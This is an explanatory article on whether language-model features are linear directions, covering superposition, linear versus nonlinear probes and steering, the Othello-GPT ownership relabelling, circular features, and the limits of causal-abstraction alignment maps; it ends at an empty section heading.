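# Are nonlinear features rare exceptions or a general limit on linear interpretability?

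## What is a linear feature, and what would count as an exception?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. In a language model, those computations produce long lists of numbers, and researchers want to know what the numbers represent. Much of their work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions that add together. Where the claim holds, researchers can use simple methods to read a concept out of a network with a weighted sum and change it by adding one vector. But some concepts do not fit the hypothesis. For example, certain models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and certain small networks distinguish stored items only by the size of a vector. Developers hope to use the simple methods to monitor models for dangerous behaviour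 and correct it, so it matters whether such cases are rare exceptions or signs of a general limit on linear interpretability.

### Reading and changing a sentiment direction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. The *activation* is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position. In a mid-sized model, it has a few thousand entries. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. For example, a model can better predict the next word of a film review if it represents whether the reviewer liked the film. If the activations at some layer differ between positive and negative reviews by a shift along one direction, and the shift grows with how positive the review is, then that direction is a sentiment direction.

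A *linear probe* is a classifier or regression that reads a feature using only a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Trained on labelled reviews, it would find weights that give high totals for praise and low totals for complaints. A *nonlinear probe* is a small neural network trained for the same job, and it can detect patterns that no weighted sum can. Success with either kind of probe doesn't prove that the network itself has the feature. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, gives the example of a network with one neuron for red squares, another for red circles and so on. A linear probe can predict "red" from these neurons, but it would be odd to say the network has a "red" feature.

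Researchers therefore also use *interventions*, in which they change an activation during a run to test whether the network uses the information in it. If adding one fixed vector to the activations makes the model's continuations more cheerful across many prompts, that vector is a *steering vector* for sentiment.

Reading and steering do not obviously involve the same direction. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch pointed out that people had used "linear representation" for three things with no evident connection: parallel differences between words (king minus queen runs parallel to man minus woman), successful linear probes, and successful steering vectors. His group proved that the three coincide under a way of measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as a person's sex and the language of the text can. The ordinary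 way of measuring angles does not generally make such concepts perpendicular.

A model presumably needs to track far more than a few thousand properties. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with one another. A probe for sentiment, for example, will also pick up a little of every other active feature. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

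To untangle the mixture, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One entry in the dictionary might respond to praise, for example. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the motivation for SAEs as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis. Finding directions with an SAE is weak evidence for that hypothesis, because an SAE builds its output by adding up directions and will return them whatever the network is doing.

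### The hypothesis, weak and strong

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. If *m* features have values *z*₁, *z*₂, … and directions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, the activation *x* is

*x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

One term might be how positive the review is, multiplied by a sentiment direction, and another might be the degree to which the text is French, multiplied by a French direction. These feature values can be very complicated functions of the text. For example, recognizing that sarcastic praise is an insult may take many layers of computation. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear.

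There are several reasons to expect features to be linear. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear functions, and a neuron that matches a template naturally fires more as the match improves. A neuron in the next layer can also pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code would need several. Representing features as directions may also let a network generalise further from what it has seen. These arguments are about efficiency, so they support a tendency rather than a law. Elhage and colleagues accept that nonlinear codes are possible, but their intuition is that such codes are generally inefficient.

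They also concede that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and they had no settled definition of a feature. They considered counting any function of the input, which is too broad, and any property humans can understand, which excludes properties that a model has discovered but we have not. Their working definition was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, which they admitted was slightly circular.

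In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes two readings of the usual claim that "networks represent features of the input as directions". The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, writing in a personal capacity while on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, and thinks the working definition in *Toy Models* already assumes the strong form.

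No amount of evidence for the weak form establishes the strong one. Researchers who look for directions find them, but the features they find may not be typical. Even a thousand linear features like sentiment would be little evidence about features that nobody has thought to look for or that the usual tools would miss. This affects safety work because, as Smith notes, some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe, a plan that depends on the strong form being true. If a model stores something important in another format, even a complete inventory of directions could leave it out.

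### Dimension and linearity come apart

The formula above combines two claims, which Chris Olah, one of its originators, separated in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that each feature is one-dimensional, a single number times a single direction. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah describes as two properties. *Composition as addition* means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their contributions. *Intensity as scaling* means that as a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer but keeps the same direction.

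A feature can have both properties and still need more than one dimension. A network might arrange emotions around a circle, with joy, surprise, anger and sadness at different angles, and use distance from the centre for strength. Mild joy and great joy would then lie on the same ray, and the network could add the whole arrangement to "this text is French". But the emotion feature would take up a plane, so there would be no single emotion direction. Intensity as scaling requires changes of meaning to be changes of angle, so it rules out a code in which moving outward along a ray turns joy into anger.

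Olah thinks it would matter much more if addition and scaling failed than if some features turned out to be multidimensional. A failure of addition and scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board", because it would reopen basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. With multidimensional features, most interpretability work could continue with little change, and might even get easier. He is less worried about these features because every point on the circle still has its own ray. Someone who only wants to detect joy can use the joy ray as an ordinary direction, so existing results with linear probes and added vectors still hold.

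That argument is good for a fixed target but weaker for moving a model smoothly from joy to anger through the emotions in between, because a straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle. Olah was not at all confident that his definitions would last.

### Stored linearly, but not readable linearly

Olah also considered requiring that a linear function be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. He left this condition out because he was unsure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) have since shown, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, that it is a substantial extra requirement. They distinguish *linear representation*, which is the sum formula, from *linear accessibility*, which means that a linear function can recover a feature's value from the activation.

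The question is how many dimensions *d* a layer needs to hold *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. If the decoder may be nonlinear, the classical theory of compressed sensing shows that on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. The decoder searches all the combinations of feature values that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value, which no weighted sum can do.

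With linear decoding, each feature *i* gets a probe vector *b*ᵢ, and the probe's reading is the inner product of *b*ᵢ with the activation:

reading of feature *i* = *z*ᵢ⟨*b*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⟩ + the sum of *z*ⱼ⟨*b*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ⟩ over all other features *j*

The second part is interference. If *k* features with values between −1 and 1 are active and the total error must stay below ε, it is enough to keep every overlap ⟨*b*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ⟩ below ε/*k*. For fixed ε, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough for random directions to have overlaps that small. Garg and colleagues also prove that at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) · log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are necessary, so this is nearly the best possible. With fewer, some probe overlaps noticeably with at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those shift its reading in the same direction, and activating them together pushes the error past ε.

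All these bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of features, so a layer can use superposition to hold exponentially many features that the next layer can read. The number of features active at once, *k*, has a larger effect. Doubling *k* roughly doubles the dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples those a linear decoder needs.

These theorems establish what is possible, not what any actual model does, but they affect how to interpret experiments. If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the network may be storing the feature nonlinearly, or it may be storing it as a direction in a space with too many other features for a weighted sum to recover it. Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's representation vector and its probe vector can be almost perpendicular, although the two must line up if all the vectors have length close to one. The direction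 that best detects sentiment may therefore differ from the one that changes it.

### Three grades of exception

The mildest kind of exception arises when a researcher probes for the wrong variable. Suppose a network processes two reviews and stores the sentiment of each along its own direction, and a researcher probes for whether the reviewers agree. They agree when both are positive or both are negative, a pattern that no weighted sum of the two sentiments can pick out. A linear probe fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, so the researcher may conclude that the feature is nonlinear, even though the network stores only the two sentiments, each as a direction. Something similar happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes did badly at telling black pieces from white ones, but did well once researchers probed for which pieces belonged to the player about to move.

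A feature is a more serious exception if it lies in a linear subspace of more than one dimension and does not split into parts that are independent or never co-occur. The imaginary circle of emotions is one example, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found real circles for days and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They state the linear representation hypothesis as two claims, that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that a model's states are sparse sums of these representations, and they dispute only the first. They accept calling their circles linear in the sense that a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them. A researcher who knows the subspace can replace what is in it without changing the rest of the activation.

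The most serious exception is a feature that no linear subspace isolates. Several features share the same directions, so projecting the activation onto any line or plane picks up a mixture of them. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports this in small recurrent networks, which store a sequence of tokens in layers of different magnitude, like an onion. Of the three grades, this one seems to threaten addition and scaling, the properties Olah thinks the field cannot do without.

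The grades sort exceptions by how a network stores a feature, and this order does not match how hard the features are to control. A *feature manifold* is the curve or surface in activation space formed by the values of one feature. A circular manifold of emotions lies in a plane, which puts it in the middle grade, but the network may never produce most of the activations in that plane. A researcher who knows the right plane can still push the model to a point that corresponds to no emotion.

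### Rare exceptions or a general limit

One view, the rare-exception reading, is that an apparently nonlinear feature is usually one that someone has described badly. The researchers most likely to hold it are Olah and his colleagues, whose paper *Toy Models of Superposition* remarks that even codes needing several layers to decode "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features". The case for this view is strong. Networks consist largely of linear maps, which gives training a reason to favour representing features as directions. The best-known failure of linear probes, on the Othello board, was resolved when Neel Nanda changed the variable being probed. Circular features are not one-dimensional, but on Olah's account linear features don't have to be. The remaining challenge is onion codes. Csordás and colleagues found these as the only solution in their smallest networks,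 while larger networks trained on the same task gave each position in the sequence its own linear subspace.

Those who see nonlinear features as a general limit give different reasons. Csordás and colleagues argue that one clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. They worry that others may have gone unnoticed, because nearly all causal tests of what networks represent intervene on linear representations, and they conclude that interpretability research should not be confined by the hypothesis. Smith doubts that all of a model's knowledge has to take the form of features. A chess program might handle knights correctly through scattered circuits and rules of thumb, without any stored representation of how a knight moves. Barez and colleagues list evidence on both sides and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some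 settings.

The boldest version concerns control. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, argue that steering activations in a straight line takes them through regions they do not normally occupy, which makes the model's outputs unnatural. They propose treating steering as a search for the right geometry instead of the right direction. This argument applies even to ordinary circles and curves within a linear subspace, so it does not depend on onion codes or anything else outside one. Someone could therefore fully accept Olah's defence of multidimensional features and still hold that linear methods are generally limited as a way to change a model's behaviour.

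The two readings disagree more about what to expect from new cases than about any single case. If nonlinear features are rare exceptions, most new anomalies should disappear once researchers choose a better variable, or at worst turn out to occupy a small subspace that adds and scales as a linear feature should. The general-limit reading predicts that straight-line steering will keep going wrong even after researchers have found the correct variable and subspace, with larger errors for features that curve more sharply. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that pattern in artificial data, where the experimenters could set the curvature. The advantage of a nonlinear steering method over a linear one grew as the curvature rose. Artificial data cannot show how sharply the features of real models curve.

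## How did the Othello board turn out to be linear after all?

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then flip. A disc can change colour many times, so working out who holds each square from a list of moves requires tracking the flips.

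In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received each move as a token naming a square, such as E3, and learned to predict the next one. The researchers gave it no rules and no description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization alone could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained the model again.

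### A board that only nonlinear probes could read

Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's 512-dimensional activations. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could detect. Nonlinear probes with a single hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%. On the untrained network they did hardly better than linear probes, so their extra power could not by itself explain the result.

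They then tested whether the model used this information. For a chosen square, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output changed to the other colour, repeated this through the later layers, and had the model predict a move. They counted the illegal moves in the model's top *N* predictions plus the legal moves missing from them, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the edit cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Over another 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

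Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This seriously challenged the linear representation hypothesis, because the nonlinear probe had both recovered the board state and guided edits that changed the model's play. According to Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Chris Olah had predicted in advance that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear.

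### Whose disc, rather than which colour

Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons. Some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 when black was about to move, and to the reverse colours when white was. This fits a detector of "theirs on D1, mine on E2" rather than a detector of black and white. Here "mine" means the colour of the player about to move.

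He then trained one linear probe on black's turns only and another on white's turns only. Each was nearly perfect, and the directions they found were almost exact opposites. In hindsight, labelling pieces as the current player's or the opponent's suits the task better than labelling them black or white, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once the colours are swapped.

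Simple algebra shows why the original linear probes had to fail. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move when *c* and *t* have the same sign, so the relative label is *m* = *c*·*t*. Multiplying both sides by *t* gives *c* = *m*·*t*, because *t*·*t* = 1.

Suppose the model stores *m* along one direction and *t* along another. A linear probe can read either of them. If it tries to read colour instead, the most it can do with these two features is form a score α*m* + β*t* + γ and answer "black" when the score is positive. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

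| Disc | Player to move | *m* | *t* | Condition on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | α + β + γ > 0 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −α − β + γ > 0 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −α + β + γ < 0 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | α − β + γ < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives γ > 0. Adding the two for white discs gives γ < 0. No weights satisfy both, which is the classic problem of reading an exclusive-or with a weighted sum. If the four cases are equally common, colour has no correlation with either *m* or *t*, and a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than chance on occupied squares.

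A nonlinear probe can easily recover colour, because *c* = |*m* + *t*| − 1 and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. Nanda suspected that Li's probe had learned something like this. The formula also explains the results of Nanda's two half-probes. On black's turns *t* is fixed at +1, so colour equals ownership, and on white's turns colour is the negative of ownership. A linear probe can therefore find a direction for colour in either half of the data, but not when the turns are mixed.

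### Why the failed probe still beat chance

An accuracy of 75 or 80% is weak evidence that the model stores colour in a roughly linear way, because most of that score comes from empty squares. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and a square stays empty until somebody plays there, so the model only has to register which moves have occurred. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this to the first layer. Its attention heads, which carry information between token positions, pass on which squares have been played. Immediately after them, a linear probe can separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

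About 53% of the squares in Li's data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed black or white at random on the rest would score about 53 + 47/2, or 76.5%. The linear probes for black and white scored close to that.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) makes a more careful comparison by measuring how well one can predict the board without using the model. Its baseline uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores flips. This baseline gets 80% of squares right, while the paper's linear probe for black and white gets only 74.5%, so the failed probe is no evidence that the model tracks flips.

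We can use the same baseline to check whether the new labels simply made the board easier to predict, in which case a high score would mean little. The baseline scores 81% on "mine", "theirs" and "empty", almost the same as before, while the linear probe scores 98.6%. The new labels are no easier to guess from the placement of discs, so the improvement must come from information about flips in the model's activations.

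Several groups have now measured the gap. Li, Nanda and Garg all used the same trained model, while Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own. These are the best accuracies each group reported across layers, except that Garg chose his layers on separate games:

| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | Garg |
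|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | – | 89.2% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | – | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

Garg's nonlinear figure is lower partly because he trained on far fewer positions. His result shows that having the right variable also helps when data is scarce. A linear probe for ownership still works almost perfectly, while a nonlinear probe for colour has to learn the exclusive-or as well.

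### Changing the board by adding a vector

To test whether the model uses the mine/theirs direction, Nanda and colleagues repeated Li's intervention with a much simpler edit. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added that square's "mine" vector, multiplied by a constant, to the activation at every layer. They also tried erasing discs by adding the "empty" vector, which Li had not done. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 cases.

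| Edit | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient edit with the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding one vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector flips discs about as well as Li's gradient edit does, and erases them better. The algebra helps explain why Li's edit worked even though the code was linear. Since *t* is fixed during a move, turning a black disc white without changing whose turn it is requires reversing *m*. A successful gradient edit therefore has to move the activation along the ownership direction somehow, which adding the vector does directly.

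This control has limits. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the model may partly repair the damage. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time in their own model. Edits in the middle layers worked, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, even though linear probes were close to their most accurate there, apparently because the model had finished using the board by then. A linear probe could also recover the board from a one-layer model, but editing it did not change the moves, whereas a model with four layers and one attention head per layer did use the board.

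These results show that reading a feature is different from controlling it, even when the feature is clearly linear. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains this by comparing the model's running activation to scratch paper. Several layers write the board there and several read it, so one layer may be enough to read the board while controlling it requires changes at more than one. A steering vector's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the feature is nonlinear.

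### What the board leaves unexplained

The model also has linear features that aren't needed to describe a position. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each square that marks whether the latest move flipped the disc there. Their linear probe detected these flips with an F1 score of 97%, which accounts for both missed flips and false alarms. Subtracting the direction for a flipped disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the feature affects play, though this edit worked less well than changing ownership.

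The list of flips is a strange thing for the model to store. A programmer would use it to update the board one move at a time, but an eight-layer transformer processes all the moves in parallel, so it cannot repeat that step sixty times. The researchers still did not know how the model combines the flips into a full board. They did find attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues found the same two types in their own model, where they made up nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4. These heads support the relative labels independently of any probe, because they already divide the moves by player.

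The end of the game fits the account less well. If the model first computed the board and then used it to choose legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves sometimes appear first, and increasingly often as the game goes on. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues considered whether the model might need only part of the board, but looser tests, such as requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, gave similar results.

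They suggest that the model has several ways of finding a move. When few empty squares are left and most are likely to be legal, the model may only need to check that a square is empty and has the right sort of neighbours. But it still uses the board late in the game, since vector edits after move 30 reduced the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves also rises late in the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This would fit with the model relying more on shortcuts at that stage, although their experiment did not test for it.

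Even with the directions for the board known, much of how the model gets from the board to its chosen move is also unexplained. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used short decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. A typical one detects that a particular diagonal makes a move legal. Switching off the neurons for such a pattern reduced the probability of the move but seldom eliminated it, which the researchers took as a sign that they were missing other mechanisms.

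### Does the result carry over to other rules and models?

Hazineh's separately trained model is evidence that the mine/theirs code isn't an accident of one training run. *MetaOthello* (2026) suggests that it isn't specific to one set of rules either. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained models on variants of the game. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it deletes the trapped discs. Linear probes could read whether a square was mine, theirs or empty in every variant.

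Chawla and colleagues trained some models on two games at once. In those models, they could use vectors from ordinary Othello to edit the board of the other game almost as well as with that game's own vectors. This held even for the variant with deletions, where the two sets of vectors were only moderately similar. They also trained a model on ordinary Othello and a copy with scrambled square names. The vectors for the two versions looked unrelated until the researchers rotated one set, after which their average cosine similarity was 0.98 (1 would mean identical directions). Randomly shuffled vectors reached only 0.68 after the same treatment.

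Researchers have looked less closely at whether larger models store the board linearly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more evidence that they can learn the layout of the board, but a model could learn the layout without storing it linearly.

### Structure shared across the squares

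A list of correct directions may still leave out how they relate to each other. A standard linear probe for the board has 192 vectors, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. The list doesn't show that "D3 is mine" and "D3 is empty" concern the same square, or that D3 is next to D4. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for a more compact description in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

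Their probe learns a vector *r*ₛ for each square *s*, a vector *f*꜀ for each label *c*, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix *B*. It then computes

score for label *c* on square *s* = *r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀

and chooses the label with the highest score. The design comes from a 1990 proposal by Paul Smolensky for storing structured information in neural networks. A network could represent "this square has this label" by multiplying a vector for the square by a vector for the label, and represent a whole board by adding up the 64 products.

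For any given square and label, the score is still a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The new probe is therefore a set of linear probes that have to share parts, and its success cannot contradict the earlier finding. With 64 numbers in each square's vector, every square could have its own slot, and the probe could just rewrite the original 192 directions. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the squares have to share slots, but the probe still reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the standard probe. When Lee and colleagues used a general-purpose method to compress the standard probe to about the same size, its accuracy fell to 85%.

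The vectors for the squares also reflect the shape of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a given square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. This fell to 24% in a control experiment where the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards. So some of the pattern comes from the probe's design and the statistics of Othello, but a good part seems to come from the model.

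Lee and colleagues also edited several squares at once by adding the separate edits together. Errors stayed close to zero with both the standard vectors and the new ones. This directly tests whether features compose by addition, the first of Olah's two properties, and the board features do. Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions in general may be projections of some richer structure. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself multiplies square vectors by label vectors, and they had to know what structure to look for before they could find it.

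### What one small model can support

Othello-GPT shows that edits guided by a nonlinear probe can control a model even when it stores the relevant feature as a direction. Successful edits of that kind therefore do not rule out a badly chosen variable. The case also deserves some extra weight because Olah made his prediction before anyone knew the answer.

The Othello result is much weaker evidence about how often other anomalies will end the same way. Othello is unusually well suited to a simple relabelling, since its rules treat the two players alike and legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Nanda notes that the game has far fewer possible states than language and a single correct solution, and that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than it needs, while language models always have less. Researchers could also compare every probe with the true board,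 but they have no such reference for most of what a language model might represent.

Even within Othello, the cleanest results come from the model trained on random games. Li and colleagues trained another model using a dataset of about 140,000 championship games, and their nonlinear probes never got below a 9.4% error rate on it. Cao and colleagues cite later work by Vafa and others, in which a model trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after a different opening that led to the same board.

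The Othello case also provides no evidence about curved features. A square is mine, theirs or empty, with no values in between, so adding a vector only has to move the activation from one state to another. The low error rates therefore don't show how well adding a vector would work for weekdays arranged in a circle, where the route between states matters.

Nanda and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that calculates gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. For Othello there are good reasons to prefer the linear description, because the attention heads divide moves by player and the ownership vectors control what the model does. Without such evidence, a researcher could make almost any representation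 look linear by choosing a convenient name for what it stores.

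## When is redefining the feature a fair rescue of linearity?

It is tempting to describe the Othello result as a change of basis, as if the researchers had looked at the same activations from a better angle. But a change of basis could not have helped. It replaces each activation *x* with *Ax*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. A linear probe with weights *W* then computes

*W*(*Ax*) = (*WA*)*x*

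which is just a weighted sum of the original entries, with weights *WA*. Any linear reading available after the change was therefore available before it, and because *A* is invertible, none disappears. The best possible linear probe for black and white gets the same score in every basis. Steering doesn't change either, since adding *v* before the change is the same as adding *Av* after it.

In the Othello work, Nanda changed the label from a disc's colour to its ownership, which is colour multiplied by a variable for whose turn it is. Multiplying two variables is nonlinear, so no matrix can compute ownership from colour and turn. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues had found was still there, but it now lay between the old label and the new one instead of between the activations and the label.

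### How redefinition can make linearity too cheap

If researchers may change the label whenever a linear probe fails, the linear representation hypothesis can never be wrong. For example, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer, like Li's, computes several weighted sums of the activation's entries, passes each through a simple nonlinear function and combines the results. Each weighted sum is linear in the activation by construction, so whenever such a probe succeeds, someone can reply that the network "really" stores the weighted sums, each along its own direction, and that the original property is only computed from them. A reply of this kind turned out to be right in Othello, but the same reply is available for any property that such a probe can read from any network, so the reply alone is not evidence for the hypothesis.

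Even an honest choice of variable can depend on who is choosing. In the gravity example from Nanda and colleagues, which Wattenberg contributed, a neuron that stores squared distance suits someone calculating forces, but not a surveyor who wants the distance itself. A third person might prefer the logarithm of the distance *r*, because it turns Newton's law into a sum:

log(force) = log *G* + log *m*₁ + log *m*₂ − 2 log *r*

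The paper's conclusion is that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

The disagreement is about more than wording, because the same edit changes distance and squared distance differently. Adding 3 to the neuron raises the squared distance by 3, which changes a distance of 1 to 2 but a distance of 10 to only about 10.15. If squared distance is the right variable, the force that the model calculates should change as if the squared distance had risen by 3 in both cases. Testing this requires looking at how the rest of the network uses the neuron. A linear classifier for "closer than 10 metres" could not settle the question, because a distance below 10 and a squared distance below 100 pick out the same cases.

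### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers can also put the nonlinearity in the tool they apply to the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that success means little when that tool is unrestricted. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm's intermediate variables and looks for an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activation into a new list of numbers in which each variable has its own positions.

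To test the map, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the numbers for one variable from the second run into the first. The map's inverse turns the altered numbers back into an activation, and the network finishes its run. The score is the share of trials in which the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, but researchers usually allow only linear maps, in practice rotations, and so assume that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace.

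Sutter and colleagues prove that without the restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
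- The network solves the task.

They consider these reasonable for modern models, though they accept that the second and third can fail.

The proof relies on there being uncountably many possible activations but only countably many inputs, which leaves uncountably many activations unused. The map encodes each activation that does occur as a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify it. Swapping one number between two codes then usually creates a combination that no input produces. Nothing constrains where the map's inverse sends that combination, so the proof sends it to an unused activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map contains a lookup table of correct answers. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

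In the experiments, they often could. The most informative experiment uses two algorithms for the same logical function. One computes "*p* and *q*" and "*q* and *r*", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "*p* or *r*" and checks whether *q* is also true. The researchers trained some small networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, so they knew which one each network used. Linear maps scored almost perfectly for the algorithm a network used, and only about 75% or 65% for the other. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly, so the researchers could no longer tell from the scores which one a network used.

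Nonlinear maps also scored over 80% on small networks with random weights. The task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that both pairs contain equal vectors or both contain unequal ones. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

The same thing happened with Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for it perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully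 trained.

The maps had limits. One candidate algorithm for the vector task copies the first vector, and no map scored much above 50% on it. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but not 1.28 million. The Pythia results also depended on the names used. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from training. When the researchers tested on entirely different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well.

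These results undermine some of the evidence for nonlinear features, because a successful edit through a flexible map may show only what the map can do, but they don't establish that features are linear. A linear map is a useful test because there is so much it cannot fit, but for the same reason it can miss something the network stores. Sutter and colleagues say that the Pythia results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these may have learned part of the task. They know of no principled way to choose a map between linear ones, which may be too weak, and unrestricted ones, which prove nothing.

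### Fixing the claim before testing it

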